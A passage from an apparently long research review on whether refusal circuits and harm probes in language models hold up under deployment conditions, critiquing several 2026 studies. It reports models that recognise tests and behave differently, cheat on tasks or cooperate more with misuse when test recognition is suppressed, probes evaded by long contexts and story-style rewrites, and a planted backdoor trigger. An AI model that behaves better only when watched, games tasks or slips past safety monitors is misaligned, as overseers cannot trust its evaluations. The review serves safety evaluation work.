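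| Attention probe with a maximum over tokens | 8.4 | 0.0 | 2.7 | 44.0 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 8.6 | 6.1 | 13.5 | 0.7 |

The attention probe did about as well as the others on short attacks but missed nearly nine in ten of the long ones, probably because the many other tokens diluted the signal from the harmful request. Suppose a probe flags prompts whose average token score is above 0, and each of the 20 tokens in a harmful request scores 4 while every other token scores −1. With 20 other tokens, the average is 1.5 and the probe flags the prompt, but with 900,000 the average is almost exactly −1 and the probe misses it. An attention probe uses a weighted average, which can reduce this problem but not remove it.

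The sliding-window probe averages over ten tokens at a time and keeps the highest average, so the request above would still score 4. But a longer prompt has more windows, and any of them can cause a false alarm. If each harmless window had an independent one-in-a-million chance of exceeding the threshold, a harmless prompt with 900,000 windows would have a 59 per cent chance of triggering a false alarm. The probe that takes the maximum over single tokens has the same problem, and it flagged 44 per cent of the long harmless prompts.

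The sliding-window probe was trained only on short prompts, yet it missed only 3 per cent of the long-context attacks. Gemini's activations therefore contained the information, and the first attention probe combined it badly. A refusal circuit could fail on long prompts for a similar reason. The model may still detect the harm, but the circuit may lack edges from the harmful request's position in the longer prompt. The researcher should restore those edges and rerun the test before concluding that the model uses another mechanism.

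The same test design would also work for a circuit. Kramár and colleagues used user traffic with personal information removed, training on traffic from one Google product and testing on traffic from another. They made the long prompts by adding whole code repositories to short requests, and put the harmful requests at the start, at the end or just before the last repository. The same short request can therefore be tested with and without the added code, which isolates the effect of length. The multi-turn conversations were synthetic, so results on them may not carry over to real users.

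Google has put probes based on this work into production, but the sliding-window probe missed 42 per cent of attacks that another model had rewritten as stories. The researchers say their techniques do not significantly reduce the success of attackers who adapt.

A probe can also fail on short requests from an unfamiliar benchmark. In *False Sense of Security*, Wang, Wei and colleagues (2025) trained probes to separate harmful requests from harmless ones in seven open models. The probes were at least 98 per cent accurate on held-out prompts from the training datasets, but between 0 and 43 per cent accurate on HarmBench and AdvBench, which were not used in training. These two benchmarks contain only harmful prompts, so an accuracy of 0 means the probe classified every prompt as harmless.

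Further experiments suggest that the probes had learned phrasing and vocabulary. The researchers had GPT-4o replace the harmful part of each request, turning "How to make a bomb" into "How to make a bread". In Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, a probe trained on AdvBench and ordinary instructions correctly classified only 21 per cent of the cleaned AdvBench requests as harmless. Accuracy rose to 96 per cent when GPT-4o also reworded the requests. Probes also flagged 40 to 80 per cent of XSTest's harmless prompts, which contain words such as "kill".

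The choice of training data may explain much of this. In the test on new benchmarks, the harmless examples were instructions, while at least one of the two harmful training sets consisted of questions. A probe could have separated them by sentence form and then classified AdvBench's harmful instructions as harmless. The results are therefore strong evidence against probes trained this way but weaker evidence against probes trained on matched pairs. Accuracy at a fixed threshold can also be very low even when a probe ranks harmful prompts above harmless ones, so a researcher should measure the ranking too.

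### When the weights change

Developers often fine-tune a model after its first release, and companies that use open models fine-tune their own copies. *Beyond Shallow Alignment* is relevant because it used different methods to train the same three base models to refuse. One version of each model learned to imitate good responses, another learned to imitate responses that began with reasoning about whether the request was safe, and a third learned to prefer good responses to bad ones.

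In Llama-3.1-8B, Gemma-2-9B and Qwen3-8B, each kind of training produced a refusal direction different from the base model's and from those of the other two trained versions. The directions from imitation and preference training were more similar to each other than either was to the direction from reasoning training. The important components also changed. In Llama, one attention head acted against refusal in all three versions. The table shows the Llama results, with percentages in the last two columns.

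| Training | Effect of the head on refusal | Jailbreak success on WildJailbreak | Harmless XSTest prompts refused |
|---|---|---|---|
| Imitation | −0.33 | 47.8 | 59.6 |
| Imitation with reasoning | −0.20 | 45.3 | 42.8 |
| Preference | −0.15 | 21.8 | 34.4 |

The head was the most influential component only after plain imitation training. After training with reasoning, an MLP in layer 31 had by far the largest effect, at 0.90. Someone relying on a circuit found in one version would therefore misjudge how much important components matter in another, even though both versions started from the same base model.

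Some of the difference may have other causes. The preference version was trained on about 11,000 prompts and the other two on 20,000. In a model trained to reason first, the decision whether to refuse may also come later in the response, so measuring all versions at the same position could compare different stages. Even for a single version, the list of top components might vary from one sample of prompts to another.

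A refusal direction can still cause refusals after fine-tuning. *How Post-Training Reshapes LLMs* (2025) took the refusal direction from the base version of Llama-3.1-8B and added it to a version fine-tuned to imitate example responses. The fine-tuned version then refused 85 per cent of inputs, more than the base model did with its own direction. The effect was weaker in Meta's finished chat version, which had also undergone preference training. These results support a use claim about steering but not a component claim.

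Fine-tuning at least leaves the components in place, so the researcher can find a head by its number in the new version. This doesn't work for a model trained from scratch, because the order of the heads within a layer is arbitrary. *Toward a Theory of Generalizability in LLM Mechanistic Interpretability Research* looked for heads that attend to the previous token in four small Pythia models, using nine training runs of each model that differed only in their random starting weights. The heads appeared at about the same point in every run, after roughly two billion tokens, but their positions varied more. Attending to the previous token is much simpler than refusing a request, so the positions of refusal circuits might vary even more. In a new model, the researcher should therefore look for heads with the same function and rerun all the transfer tests.

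After a fine-tuning update, the quickest check is to run the old circuit with the new weights on the old prompts. If its faithfulness has fallen, the researcher repeats the search on the new weights and compares the overlap between the old and new circuits with the overlap between reruns on the old weights. If reruns on the old weights overlap by only 0.55, an overlap of 0.50 after the update is little evidence of a real change. Circuits can also drift gradually during a training run, as in SafeEvo, so a result from one checkpoint may not hold for the next.

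### When the model recognises a test

Models can often detect whether a prompt comes from a test, an ability researchers call evaluation awareness, and may behave differently if it does. This matters for refusal circuits because most discovery sets and held-out sets are recognisable benchmarks.

A model can recognise a test without mentioning it, so researchers look for signs of recognition in its activations. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (Heidari, Memarian and Rabusseau, 2026) did this in six open models. The researchers took 16 pairs of prompts, such as "You are talking to a real user" and "You are talking to an AI evaluator", and subtracted the average activations for one kind of prompt from those for the other to get a direction. They used this direction to separate real user conversations from prompts in an honesty benchmark. At the best layer in each model, a random benchmark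 prompt scored as more test-like than a random conversation more than 70 per cent of the time. The two sources also differ in topic and style, which may explain part of this result.

A judge found no sign of awareness of being tested in at least 93.9 per cent of each model's responses. The internal signal was hardly better than a random direction at predicting which responses did show signs. Searching responses for remarks about being tested is therefore a poor way to find out whether a circuit works only when the model recognises a test.

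Developers have begun to measure whether commercial models detect that they are being tested. *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni et al., 2026) describes a method that trains one copy of a model to describe an activation in words and another to reconstruct the activation from the description. Anthropic used this method on Claude Opus 4.6 before release and found cases where the model's activations represented the situation as a test but its output didn't mention this.

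*Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) reports the latest figures, from the system card for Claude Mythos 5.2. In 43 per cent of audit transcripts, internal readings linked the model's recognition that it was being tested to a concrete choice. The figures for three earlier Claude models were 36, 35 and 32 per cent. These scores come from one AI system's investigation and another's judgement, so they are not direct measurements. cheema mainly objects that the card gives little or no estimate of how recognition changed the model's behaviour, or in which direction.

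Other evidence suggests that recognizing a test can affect a model's behavior. Transformer's *Claude Sonnet 4.5 knows when it's being tested* describes an experiment in which Anthropic suppressed features related to fake or suspicious content. The model then mentioned being tested less often and in some cases misbehaved more, although it still behaved at least as well as earlier Claude models. *Evaluation Awareness*, an unofficial summary of Anthropic's findings on Claude Mythos Preview, reports a result more directly relevant to refusal. Suppressing test recognition and related concepts made the model cooperate more with misuse and with harmful system prompts.

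In a tentative experiment reported in *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, peralice (2026) changed only the prompt, adding one line to say that the environment was part of a benchmark of agent behaviour. Claude Fable 5.2's rate of cheating on a task fell from 34 to 7 per cent, while Fable 5.1's fell only from 57 to 53 per cent. The experiment did not test refusal, which may respond differently.

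Suppose a model refuses 98 per cent of harmful requests that look like tests, but only 90 per cent of the same requests when they look real. A researcher finds a refusal circuit by comparing harmful benchmark prompts with harmless twins from the same benchmark. Both prompts in a pair look like tests, so the search misses the components that recognise tests. The researcher then replaces the activity of components outside the circuit with their values on the twins, and these values still make refusal more likely because the twins look like tests. With the same replacement values, the circuit would match the model on any other recognisable benchmark but refuse realistic requests too often. Matching the model on recognisable tests alone is therefore weak evidence that the circuit will match it in deployment.

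To check for this, the researcher can write each request twice, once in benchmark form and once inside a realistic conversation, and run the full model and the circuit on both. If the model and circuit agree only on the benchmark form, the researcher can suppress the test-recognition direction in the full model and see whether it refuses less often on that form. Suppressing a random direction of the same size is a useful control. However, *Evaluation Awareness Is Not One Capability* (2026) found that steering at a single layer barely changed behaviour in three models, even though probes detected the signal well. If suppression at one layer has no effect, the researcher should try several layers before ruling out test recognition.

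### A test plan

The plan starts close to the benchmark and adds realism gradually, so that a failure has few possible causes.

1. Rerun the held-out test with the exact chat template, system prompt and numerical precision used in deployment.
2. Take 300 harmful requests and their harmless twins, and change one condition at a time. Run the full model and the circuit on every prompt.
3. Combine the conditions.
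4. Test on conversations from users who have agreed to this use, or on synthetic conversations if there are too few.
5. Repeat a fixed part of the test after every change to the weights, the template or the system prompt.

In step 2, running the full model each time prevents the common mistake of judging the circuit by its refusal rate alone. If the full model's refusal rate falls from 98 to 70 per cent in long conversations and the circuit's rate falls by the same amount on the same prompts, the circuit has transferred and the model has a safety problem. If the circuit's rate stays at 98 per cent, the circuit has failed to transfer.

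Step 3 could require many tests, since nine conditions with two settings each have 512 combinations. Six well-chosen combinations are enough to include every pair of settings, such as a long context with a quantised model or a long context with an unquantised one. If one of the six fails, the researcher removes its conditions one by one to find which ones caused the failure. This design can miss failures that need three conditions at once, so the researcher should also test combinations that are common in actual use.

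Synthetic conversations avoid most privacy problems, but the model may recognise them as tests more easily than real ones. The researcher can check this by measuring the test-recognition signal on both synthetic conversations and real ones used with consent. If the signal is much stronger on the synthetic conversations, the results from them should count for less.

### How many trials a rare failure needs

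A test without failures doesn't show that the failure rate is zero. If each trial fails with probability p, the chance of seeing no failures in n independent trials is (1 − p)ⁿ. The 95 per cent upper bound is the value of p that makes this chance equal to 0.05:

p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n), which is about 3/n

If a circuit never fails in 300 trials, the upper bound on its failure rate is 0.99 per cent at 95 per cent confidence. A circuit that fails once in 1,000 trials on average would still get through 300 trials without a failure 74 per cent of the time. The table gives the number of trials needed for various bounds at the same confidence level.

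| Bound on the failure rate | Trials needed with no failures | Trials needed with one failure |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 20 | 59 | 93 |
| 1 in 100 | 299 | 473 |
| 1 in 1,000 | 2,995 | 4,742 |
| 1 in 10,000 | 29,956 | 47,437 |

The researcher should decide beforehand how many trials to run and how many failures to allow. Someone who sees one failure in 300 trials and then adds 173 more has had two chances to pass, so the confidence is below 95 per cent.

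With a failure rate of up to 1 in 10,000, a service that receives 50,000 harmful requests a day could still have five failures a day. The number of trials needed also rises with the number of conditions. To be 95 per cent confident that the failure rate is below 1 per cent in all nine conditions, the researcher needs about 520 trials without failures in each, or 4,680 in total.

As with the percentile bounds earlier, the trials have to be independent and come from the conditions the claim covers. Twenty turns of one conversation are not 20 independent trials, and neither are 20 sampled responses to one prompt.

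If the judge misses half of all failures, detecting none in 300 trials gives an upper bound on the failure rate of about 2 per cent instead of 1. False alarms add work. If the judge wrongly flags 1 per cent of 30,000 responses, someone has to read 300 extra responses.

### What limits these tests

The first obstacle is closed weights. Ablation requires access to the model's activations, so an outsider who can only send prompts and read responses can't tell which components produced a refusal. Yin and colleagues acknowledge that this may make their method impractical for proprietary systems. The developer can run the tests, but others then have to trust the results. Help Net Security reports that the UK AI Security Institute, METR and another outside group tested the model behind Mythos 5.2 before its release. To test a circuit, such groups would need access to the weights or to a tool that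 runs ablations for them.

Privacy rules limit the use of real conversations, which can contain medical details, passwords or company secrets. Removing personal information helps, but it can remove context that made a request harmful, such as the name of an intended victim. Users who agree to share their conversations may differ from those who don't. For example, people planning a crime are unlikely to agree.

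Real traffic is unlabeled, so someone has to decide whether each request is harmful and whether the response was a refusal. A security question can be legitimate or criminal depending on who asks it. Kramár and colleagues relied on cybersecurity experts for their short attack prompts. Harmful requests are also rare. If one request in 1,000 is harmful, finding 30,000 of them means searching 30 million requests, and a classifier used for the search will miss some of the unusual ones that are most important to test.

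Computing costs also limit the tests. In the Gemini study, training a probe on long prompts cost 22 times as much as training on short ones. Testing a circuit on 30,000 prompts of 900,000 tokens each means running 27 billion tokens through both the full model and the circuit. A developer could afford 300 such prompts much more easily, but would have to accept a bound of about 1 per cent for long contexts. The remaining budget could go to shorter conversations, where 30,000 trials are more realistic.

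## Checking published refusal circuits against these tests

In four studies from 2026, researchers found parts of a model that contribute to refusal and tested the result on at least one benchmark not used in the search. SafeEvo is the main case here because Yu and colleagues make the strongest claim for their circuits and report the most checks on them.

### How SafeEvo finds a circuit

Yu and colleagues searched for refusal circuits in Llama-3-8B, Qwen2.5-7B and Mistral-7B. The first two are base models. The appendix shows that the third was Mistral's Instruct version, although the main results present it as a base model. The researchers took their prompts from LLM-LAT, a dataset that pairs each harmful request with both a refusal and a harmful answer, and used 100 requests for the search and 50 for validation.

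Each MLP neuron has a score q, which starts at 0.2. A function σ converts the score to a number between 0 and 1, and the neuron is on when σ(q) is above 0.5, which happens when q is above 0. A switch that jumps between off and on has no useful slope for an optimiser to follow. The search therefore runs the model with hard switches but adjusts the scores using the slope of the smooth σ(q), a technique called a straight-through estimator. It tries to minimise

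loss = L(circuit, refusals) + L(remainder, harmful answers) + 0.05 × size

Here L is the average negative log-probability of the tokens in the target response. If the circuit gives every token of a refusal a probability of 0.9, L is about 0.1, and if it gives each one 0.1, L is 2.3. As described earlier, the three terms favor a circuit that refuses, a remainder that complies, and a small circuit. Without the second term, the search could leave every neuron on. The size term adds up the average σ(q) in each of the MLP's weight matrices.

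This loss uses only harmful prompts. A circuit that gave the same refusal to every prompt would do well on the first term, and nothing in the loss would correct it. The loss also does not reward the circuit for complying when the full model complies.

The search made only two passes through the 100 requests, or 50 updates. The researchers then kept the highest-scoring neurons, which made up under 1 per cent of each model (10,376 in Llama, 9,972 in Qwen and 7,677 in Mistral). The lowest score kept in Llama was 0.496, well above the cutoff of 0 used during the search, so the final circuit may be smaller than the one the optimiser was adjusting.

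### The 100 per cent refusal rate

Yu and colleagues tested the circuits on harmful requests from BeaverTails. The last column of the table is calculated from their results.

| Model | Full model refuses | Circuit alone refuses | Model without the circuit refuses | Circuit's rate divided by the full model's |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-8B | 48% | 100% | 0% | 2.1 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 35% | 100% | 0% | 2.8 |
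| Mistral-7B-Instruct | 16% | 100% | 0% | 6.4 |

According to the appendix, this test used 50 prompts. A circuit with a true refusal rate of 94 per cent would refuse all 50 about one time in 20, so the result can't rule out occasional failures. The full models' rates seem to come from a different number of prompts, because Llama's is 48.04 per cent and 50 prompts can only give multiples of 2 per cent. But the gap between 48 and 100 per cent is far too large for sampling error to explain.

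The other two circuits are even less faithful than the Llama circuit discussed earlier. The paper doesn't report how often the model refuses with all its MLP neurons off. If that rate is zero, the last column equals the faithfulness score. If it is above zero but below the full model's rate, the score is even further above 1. All three circuits exceed the upper limit of 1.2 in the earlier example of a refutable claim. The full Llama model doesn't refuse roughly 52 per cent of requests, but its circuit does. For Mistral, the figure is 84 per cent.

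Yu and colleagues do not report how often the isolated circuits refuse harmless prompts, so the circuits might refuse everything. Their comparison of training methods shows that testing only on harmful prompts can be misleading. After training with SN-Tune, an earlier method that updates selected "safety neurons", Llama gave no harmful answers on HarmBench or AdvBench, but it also refused 86.4 per cent of XSTest's harmless prompts.

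The researchers, however, set out to find parts that can express refusal, which needn't match when the model refuses. The circuit could be an output stage that produces the refusal, while neurons outside it help determine when the model refuses. In that case, the BeaverTails result shows that the ability to write refusals carries over from one set of harmful prompts to another, but it wouldn't explain why the model refuses one request and answers another.

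### Ablating the circuit on HarmBench

The ablation results are stronger evidence that the circuits matter. Yu and colleagues set the circuit's neurons to zero and ran each model on 159 HarmBench prompts, which they had not used in the search. They then repeated this with a random set of neurons. The table gives percentages of responses, and "harmful" means Llama Guard 3, a safety classifier, labelled the response unsafe.

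| Model | Refusals: intact | Refusals: circuit ablated | Refusals: random set ablated | Harmful: intact | Harmful: circuit ablated | Harmful: random set ablated |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-8B | 55 | 0 | 38 | 48 | 91 | 49 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 61 | 1 | 23 | 33 | 89 | 64 |
| Mistral-7B-Instruct | 36 | 1 | 42 | 42 | 88 | 35 |

With its circuit ablated, no model refused more than one of the 159 prompts. The researchers also ablated an empty set to check that their software had no effect of its own, and this reproduced the original responses exactly.

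The random sets are well matched to the circuit, with the same number of neurons in each weight matrix. However, the researchers drew only one set per model, and the effects varied widely. In Qwen, the random set produced nearly two-thirds of the circuit's effect on refusals and more than half of its effect on harmful responses. In Mistral, the random set made refusals more common. With only one set, we can't tell whether Qwen is unusually fragile or the set happened to include something important. Comparing the circuit with 29 random sets, the number calculated earlier, would take 4,611 responses per model.

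A random set of neurons is also a weak control, because the search chose neurons whose removal makes harmful answers more likely. A stricter control would be to run the same search for an arbitrary behaviour, such as always replying with a recipe. If the search could also find a circuit for that behaviour using under 1 per cent of the neurons, finding one for refusal would be weaker evidence about how the model normally refuses.

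The refusal counts are somewhat imprecise. The researchers applied a refusal classifier to the first 150 characters of each response and used Llama Guard to score harm separately. For the intact Llama model, the exact refusal and harm rates are 55.35 and 48.43 per cent, which add up to more than 100, so at least six of the 159 responses were counted as both refusals and harmful.

### Repeated searches and changing weights

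Yu and colleagues report that their circuits are unstable. Independent searches at the same training checkpoint gave circuits with an average overlap of 0.26, far above the chance level of about 0.005. But two circuits of 10,376 neurons with this overlap would each still contain about 6,100 neurons that the other lacks.

The researchers conclude that the model implements refusal redundantly, and suggest that the shared neurons may handle basic language. They don't report ablating the shared neurons alone, which would be a good test of whether all the circuits depend on them. A search of 50 updates may also stop before it settles, so some of the disagreement between circuits could be noise. Longer searches or the voting procedure for certified circuits would help filter it out.

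To study changes in the weights, the researchers trained Llama to refuse and searched for a circuit at successive checkpoints, starting each search from the previous circuit. The overlap between circuits from consecutive checkpoints fell from 0.98 at the start to 0.78 after 20 checkpoints. The base model's circuit had an overlap of about 0.60 with the later ones.

These figures aren't comparable with the 0.26, because starting the search from the previous circuit tends to keep the overlap high. A fair baseline would repeat the search from the same starting circuit without changing the weights. The researchers also don't report running the base model's circuit with the later weights, so the old circuit might still work even though the search finds a different one during safety training.

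### Training only the circuit

The best evidence for a use claim comes from training. Yu and colleagues trained each model to refuse but allowed only the weights of the circuit's neurons to change. For comparison, they did the same with random sets of equally many neurons. The table gives the percentage of harmful responses on HarmBench after training, averaged over four training seeds, with standard deviations.

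| Model | Circuit trained | Random set trained | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-8B | 5.5 ± 3.3 | 20.3 ± 6.0 | 14.8 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 11.3 ± 5.5 | 19.8 ± 3.4 | 8.5 |
| Mistral-7B-Instruct | 5.4 ± 2.4 | 12.6 ± 7.0 | 7.2 |

The paper's confidence intervals for all three differences exclude zero, but they come from resampling the prompts, which leaves out most of the variation between training runs. A rough calculation from the spread between seeds gives 95 per cent intervals of about 6 to 24 points for Llama, 0 to 17 for Qwen and −3 to 18 for Mistral, so the advantage is clear in Llama, borderline in Qwen and uncertain in Mistral. A larger comparison supports the Llama result. The worst run with the circuit had a lower rate of harmful responses (8.8 per cent) than the best of 18 runs with random sets (11.3 per cent).

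In Qwen and Mistral, the circuits used for training differ from those used for ablation. The trained Qwen circuit has 3,594 neurons, while the ablated one has 9,972. The ablation and training results for these two models therefore can't be combined as evidence about a single circuit.

The benefit also depended on the test prompts. After this training, Llama refused only 1.6 per cent of XSTest's harmless prompts, compared with 18.8 per cent after ordinary fine-tuning. But on XSTest's 200 harmful prompts, which resemble the harmless ones, its rate of harmful responses fell only from 64.5 to 62.0 per cent, while ordinary fine-tuning reduced it to 50.5 per cent. Llama may have refused so few harmless prompts partly because it learned to refuse only obviously harmful requests.

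The results also depended on the training method. When the researchers trained Qwen on preferences between safe and harmful answers, the circuit and the random set both reduced harmful responses on HarmBench to zero, but the random set caused less over-refusal (8.0 per cent compared with 17.6 per cent).

### SafeSeek and the problem of broken text

*SafeSeek* (Yu, Fu and colleagues, 2026) used a similar search on two chat models, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and Qwen3-8B. It appeared seven months before SafeEvo and has the same first author. The researchers again searched with 100 LLM-LAT entries but tested the results on AgentHarm, a benchmark of harmful tasks for AI agents. Their search covered attention heads as well as neurons and learned two masks, one for a circuit that refuses and one for a remainder that complies.

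On AgentHarm, the full Llama model gave harmful responses 7.9 per cent of the time and the isolated circuit never did. Removing a small set of parts raised the rate to 81.5 per cent but lowered accuracy on MMLU, a general knowledge test, by only 5.5 points. This is good evidence that the removed parts matter for safety on a very different set of prompts.

The set they removed differs from the circuit they isolated. The isolated circuit contains 0.32 per cent of the heads and 1.38 per cent of the neurons, while the removed set contains 3.03 per cent of the heads and 0.79 per cent of the neurons. The sufficiency and necessity results therefore describe different parts of the model. A search restricted to neurons found another set, containing only 0.32 per cent of the neurons, and removing it raised harmful responses on AgentHarm to 96.6 per cent.

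The isolated circuit's perfect score is hard to interpret because the researchers infer refusal from the absence of harmful responses. With about 99 per cent of the heads and neurons off, the model might write nonsense, which would also count as harmless. This problem appears in a separate *SafeSeek* experiment. One version of the search seemed to remove a planted behaviour completely, but the model's score on GSM8K maths problems also fell to zero. The researchers attribute the apparent success to the model collapsing.

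That planted behaviour was a backdoor, which makes a model behave differently when a prompt contains a secret trigger. The researchers trained the chat models to refuse any request that began with a particular phrase. The circuit they isolated refused every request with the phrase and almost none without it. Unlike the search for the safety circuit, this one included harmless requests without the trigger. A fixed phrase is much easier to recognise than harm, but the experiment suggests that a search for a refusal circuit could include harmless prompts too.

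### Editing weights within a circuit

Kasliwal, Seth and Sankarapu (2026), in *C-ΔΘ Circuit Restricted Weight Arithmetic for Selective Refusal*, used a circuit to decide which weights to edit. They ran EAP-IG on pairs of harmful and harmless prompts and selected the highest-scoring parts of the MLP outputs. They then trained two copies of the model on the harmful prompts, one to refuse and one to comply, allowing only the selected weights to change. The edited weights are

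new weights = old weights + α × (refusing copy − complying copy)

where α sets the strength of the edit. The researchers tested six chat models in five harm categories. The edits raised refusals of harmful prompts from between 1 and 65 per cent to between 24 and 94 per cent. Refusals of harmless prompts stayed between 1.0 and 10.6 per cent.

These results come from testing the edited model, not the isolated circuit, so they bear mainly on the use claim. Kasliwal and colleagues also edited the lowest-scoring parts of each model, which is an unusually informative control. In Gemma-3-4B, this control edit produced more refusals of harmful prompts than editing the circuit did in four of the five categories. For crime, the model refused 91.0 per cent of harmful prompts after the control edit and 88.2 per cent after the circuit edit, but it also refused 12.8 per cent of harmless prompts after the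 control edit, compared with 1.2 per cent after the circuit edit. In Llama-3.2-3B, editing the circuit produced more refusals of harmful prompts in every category except crime.

A rise in refusals after an edit is therefore weak evidence that the edited parts caused refusals before the edit. The circuit's clearest advantage in Gemma is that it makes the model refuse more selectively. For a fairer comparison, the researchers could adjust α until both edits produced the same refusal rate on harmful prompts, then compare their refusal rates on harmless ones.

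Kasliwal and colleagues tested two of the models on SORRY-Bench, which they had not used to make the edits. The edit for crime raised Gemma's overall refusal rate from 63 to 86 per cent and its rate on the legal prompts from 20 to 80 per cent. They describe this spread to another category as beneficial, but a developer who wanted the model to keep answering legal questions would see it as a side effect. The spread supports the claim that the edit affects refusal in general but counts against the claim that it is specific to crime.

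Transfer between categories was also uneven. The edit for hate speech lowered Gemma's refusal rate on crime prompts from 76 to 69 per cent. Some category results rest on very few prompts. The health scores are all multiples of 10 per cent, as they would be for a single SORRY-Bench category of ten prompts. The researchers used only one random seed. They also generated at most 50 tokens per response, so they could have missed responses that began with a refusal and complied later. They acknowledge that failures tend to occur on prompts unlike the pairs used to find the circuit.

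### How the four studies compare

The fourth study, *CRaFT* (Kim, Jin and colleagues, 2026), ranks individual features by their influence on whether a small Gemma model refuses or complies. Suppressing the top feature raised the average rate of unsafe responses across four benchmarks from 6.7 to 48.2 per cent. The feature therefore affects refusal on prompts outside the discovery set, although about half the responses remained safe. Four ranking methods each picked a different top feature, and only two of those features had much effect. The four benchmarks share some material, so they provide less evidence than four independent tests would.

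Kim and colleagues also found that a safety classifier can label broken or repetitive text unsafe, so they had a second judge rate how specific and convincing each response was. The classifier labelled 41.4 per cent of a rival method's responses unsafe, which was fairly close to the result for their own method, but the judge gave the rival 1.37 out of 5 and theirs 2.50. The ablation results in SafeEvo and *SafeSeek* rely on an earlier version of the same classifier, so they could overstate harmful compliance if ablation made the model write broken or repetitive text.

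| Test | SafeEvo | SafeSeek | Kasliwal and colleagues | CRaFT |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Discovery set | 100 LLM-LAT requests | 100 LLM-LAT entries | Harmful and harmless pairs in five categories | 100 WildJailbreak prompts on which the model was close to both refusing and complying |
| Held-out set | BeaverTails and HarmBench | AgentHarm | SORRY-Bench, for two of six models | JailbreakBench, HarmBench, AdvBench and SORRY-Bench |
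| Harmless controls | XSTest for the trained model, none for the isolated circuit | None in the main text for the isolated safety circuit | A general harmless set, for the edited model | None |
| Comparison parts | One matched random set per model for ablation, several for training | None in the main text for the safety circuit | The lowest-scoring parts | Features chosen by other rankings, but no random ones |
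| Adversarial prompts | None | None in the main text | None in the main text | Only as rival methods |
| Repeated discovery | Average overlap of 0.26 | None in the main text | None in the main text | None on new samples of prompts |
| Deployment conditions | Changes to the weights during safety training | None in the main text | None in the main text | None |
| Main held-out result | The circuit alone refuses all 50 prompts, and ablating it removes nearly all refusals | Removing parts of Llama raises harmful responses from 7.9 to 81.5 per cent | Edits raise refusals from 63 to 66–86 per cent in Gemma and from 68 to 70–83 per cent in Llama | Suppressing one feature raises unsafe responses from 6.7 to 48.2 per cent |

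The results in the last row come from different models and interventions, so they don't rank the methods.

One of the missing tests would take very little work because Yu and colleagues have released their code. Another researcher could run the isolated Llama circuit on XSTest's 250 harmless prompts, of which the full model refuses two (0.8 per cent). If the circuit also refused only a few and answered the rest sensibly, its perfect score on BeaverTails would be much better evidence that it responds to harm. If it refused nearly all 250, the circuit would be a set of neurons that produces refusals whatever the request.
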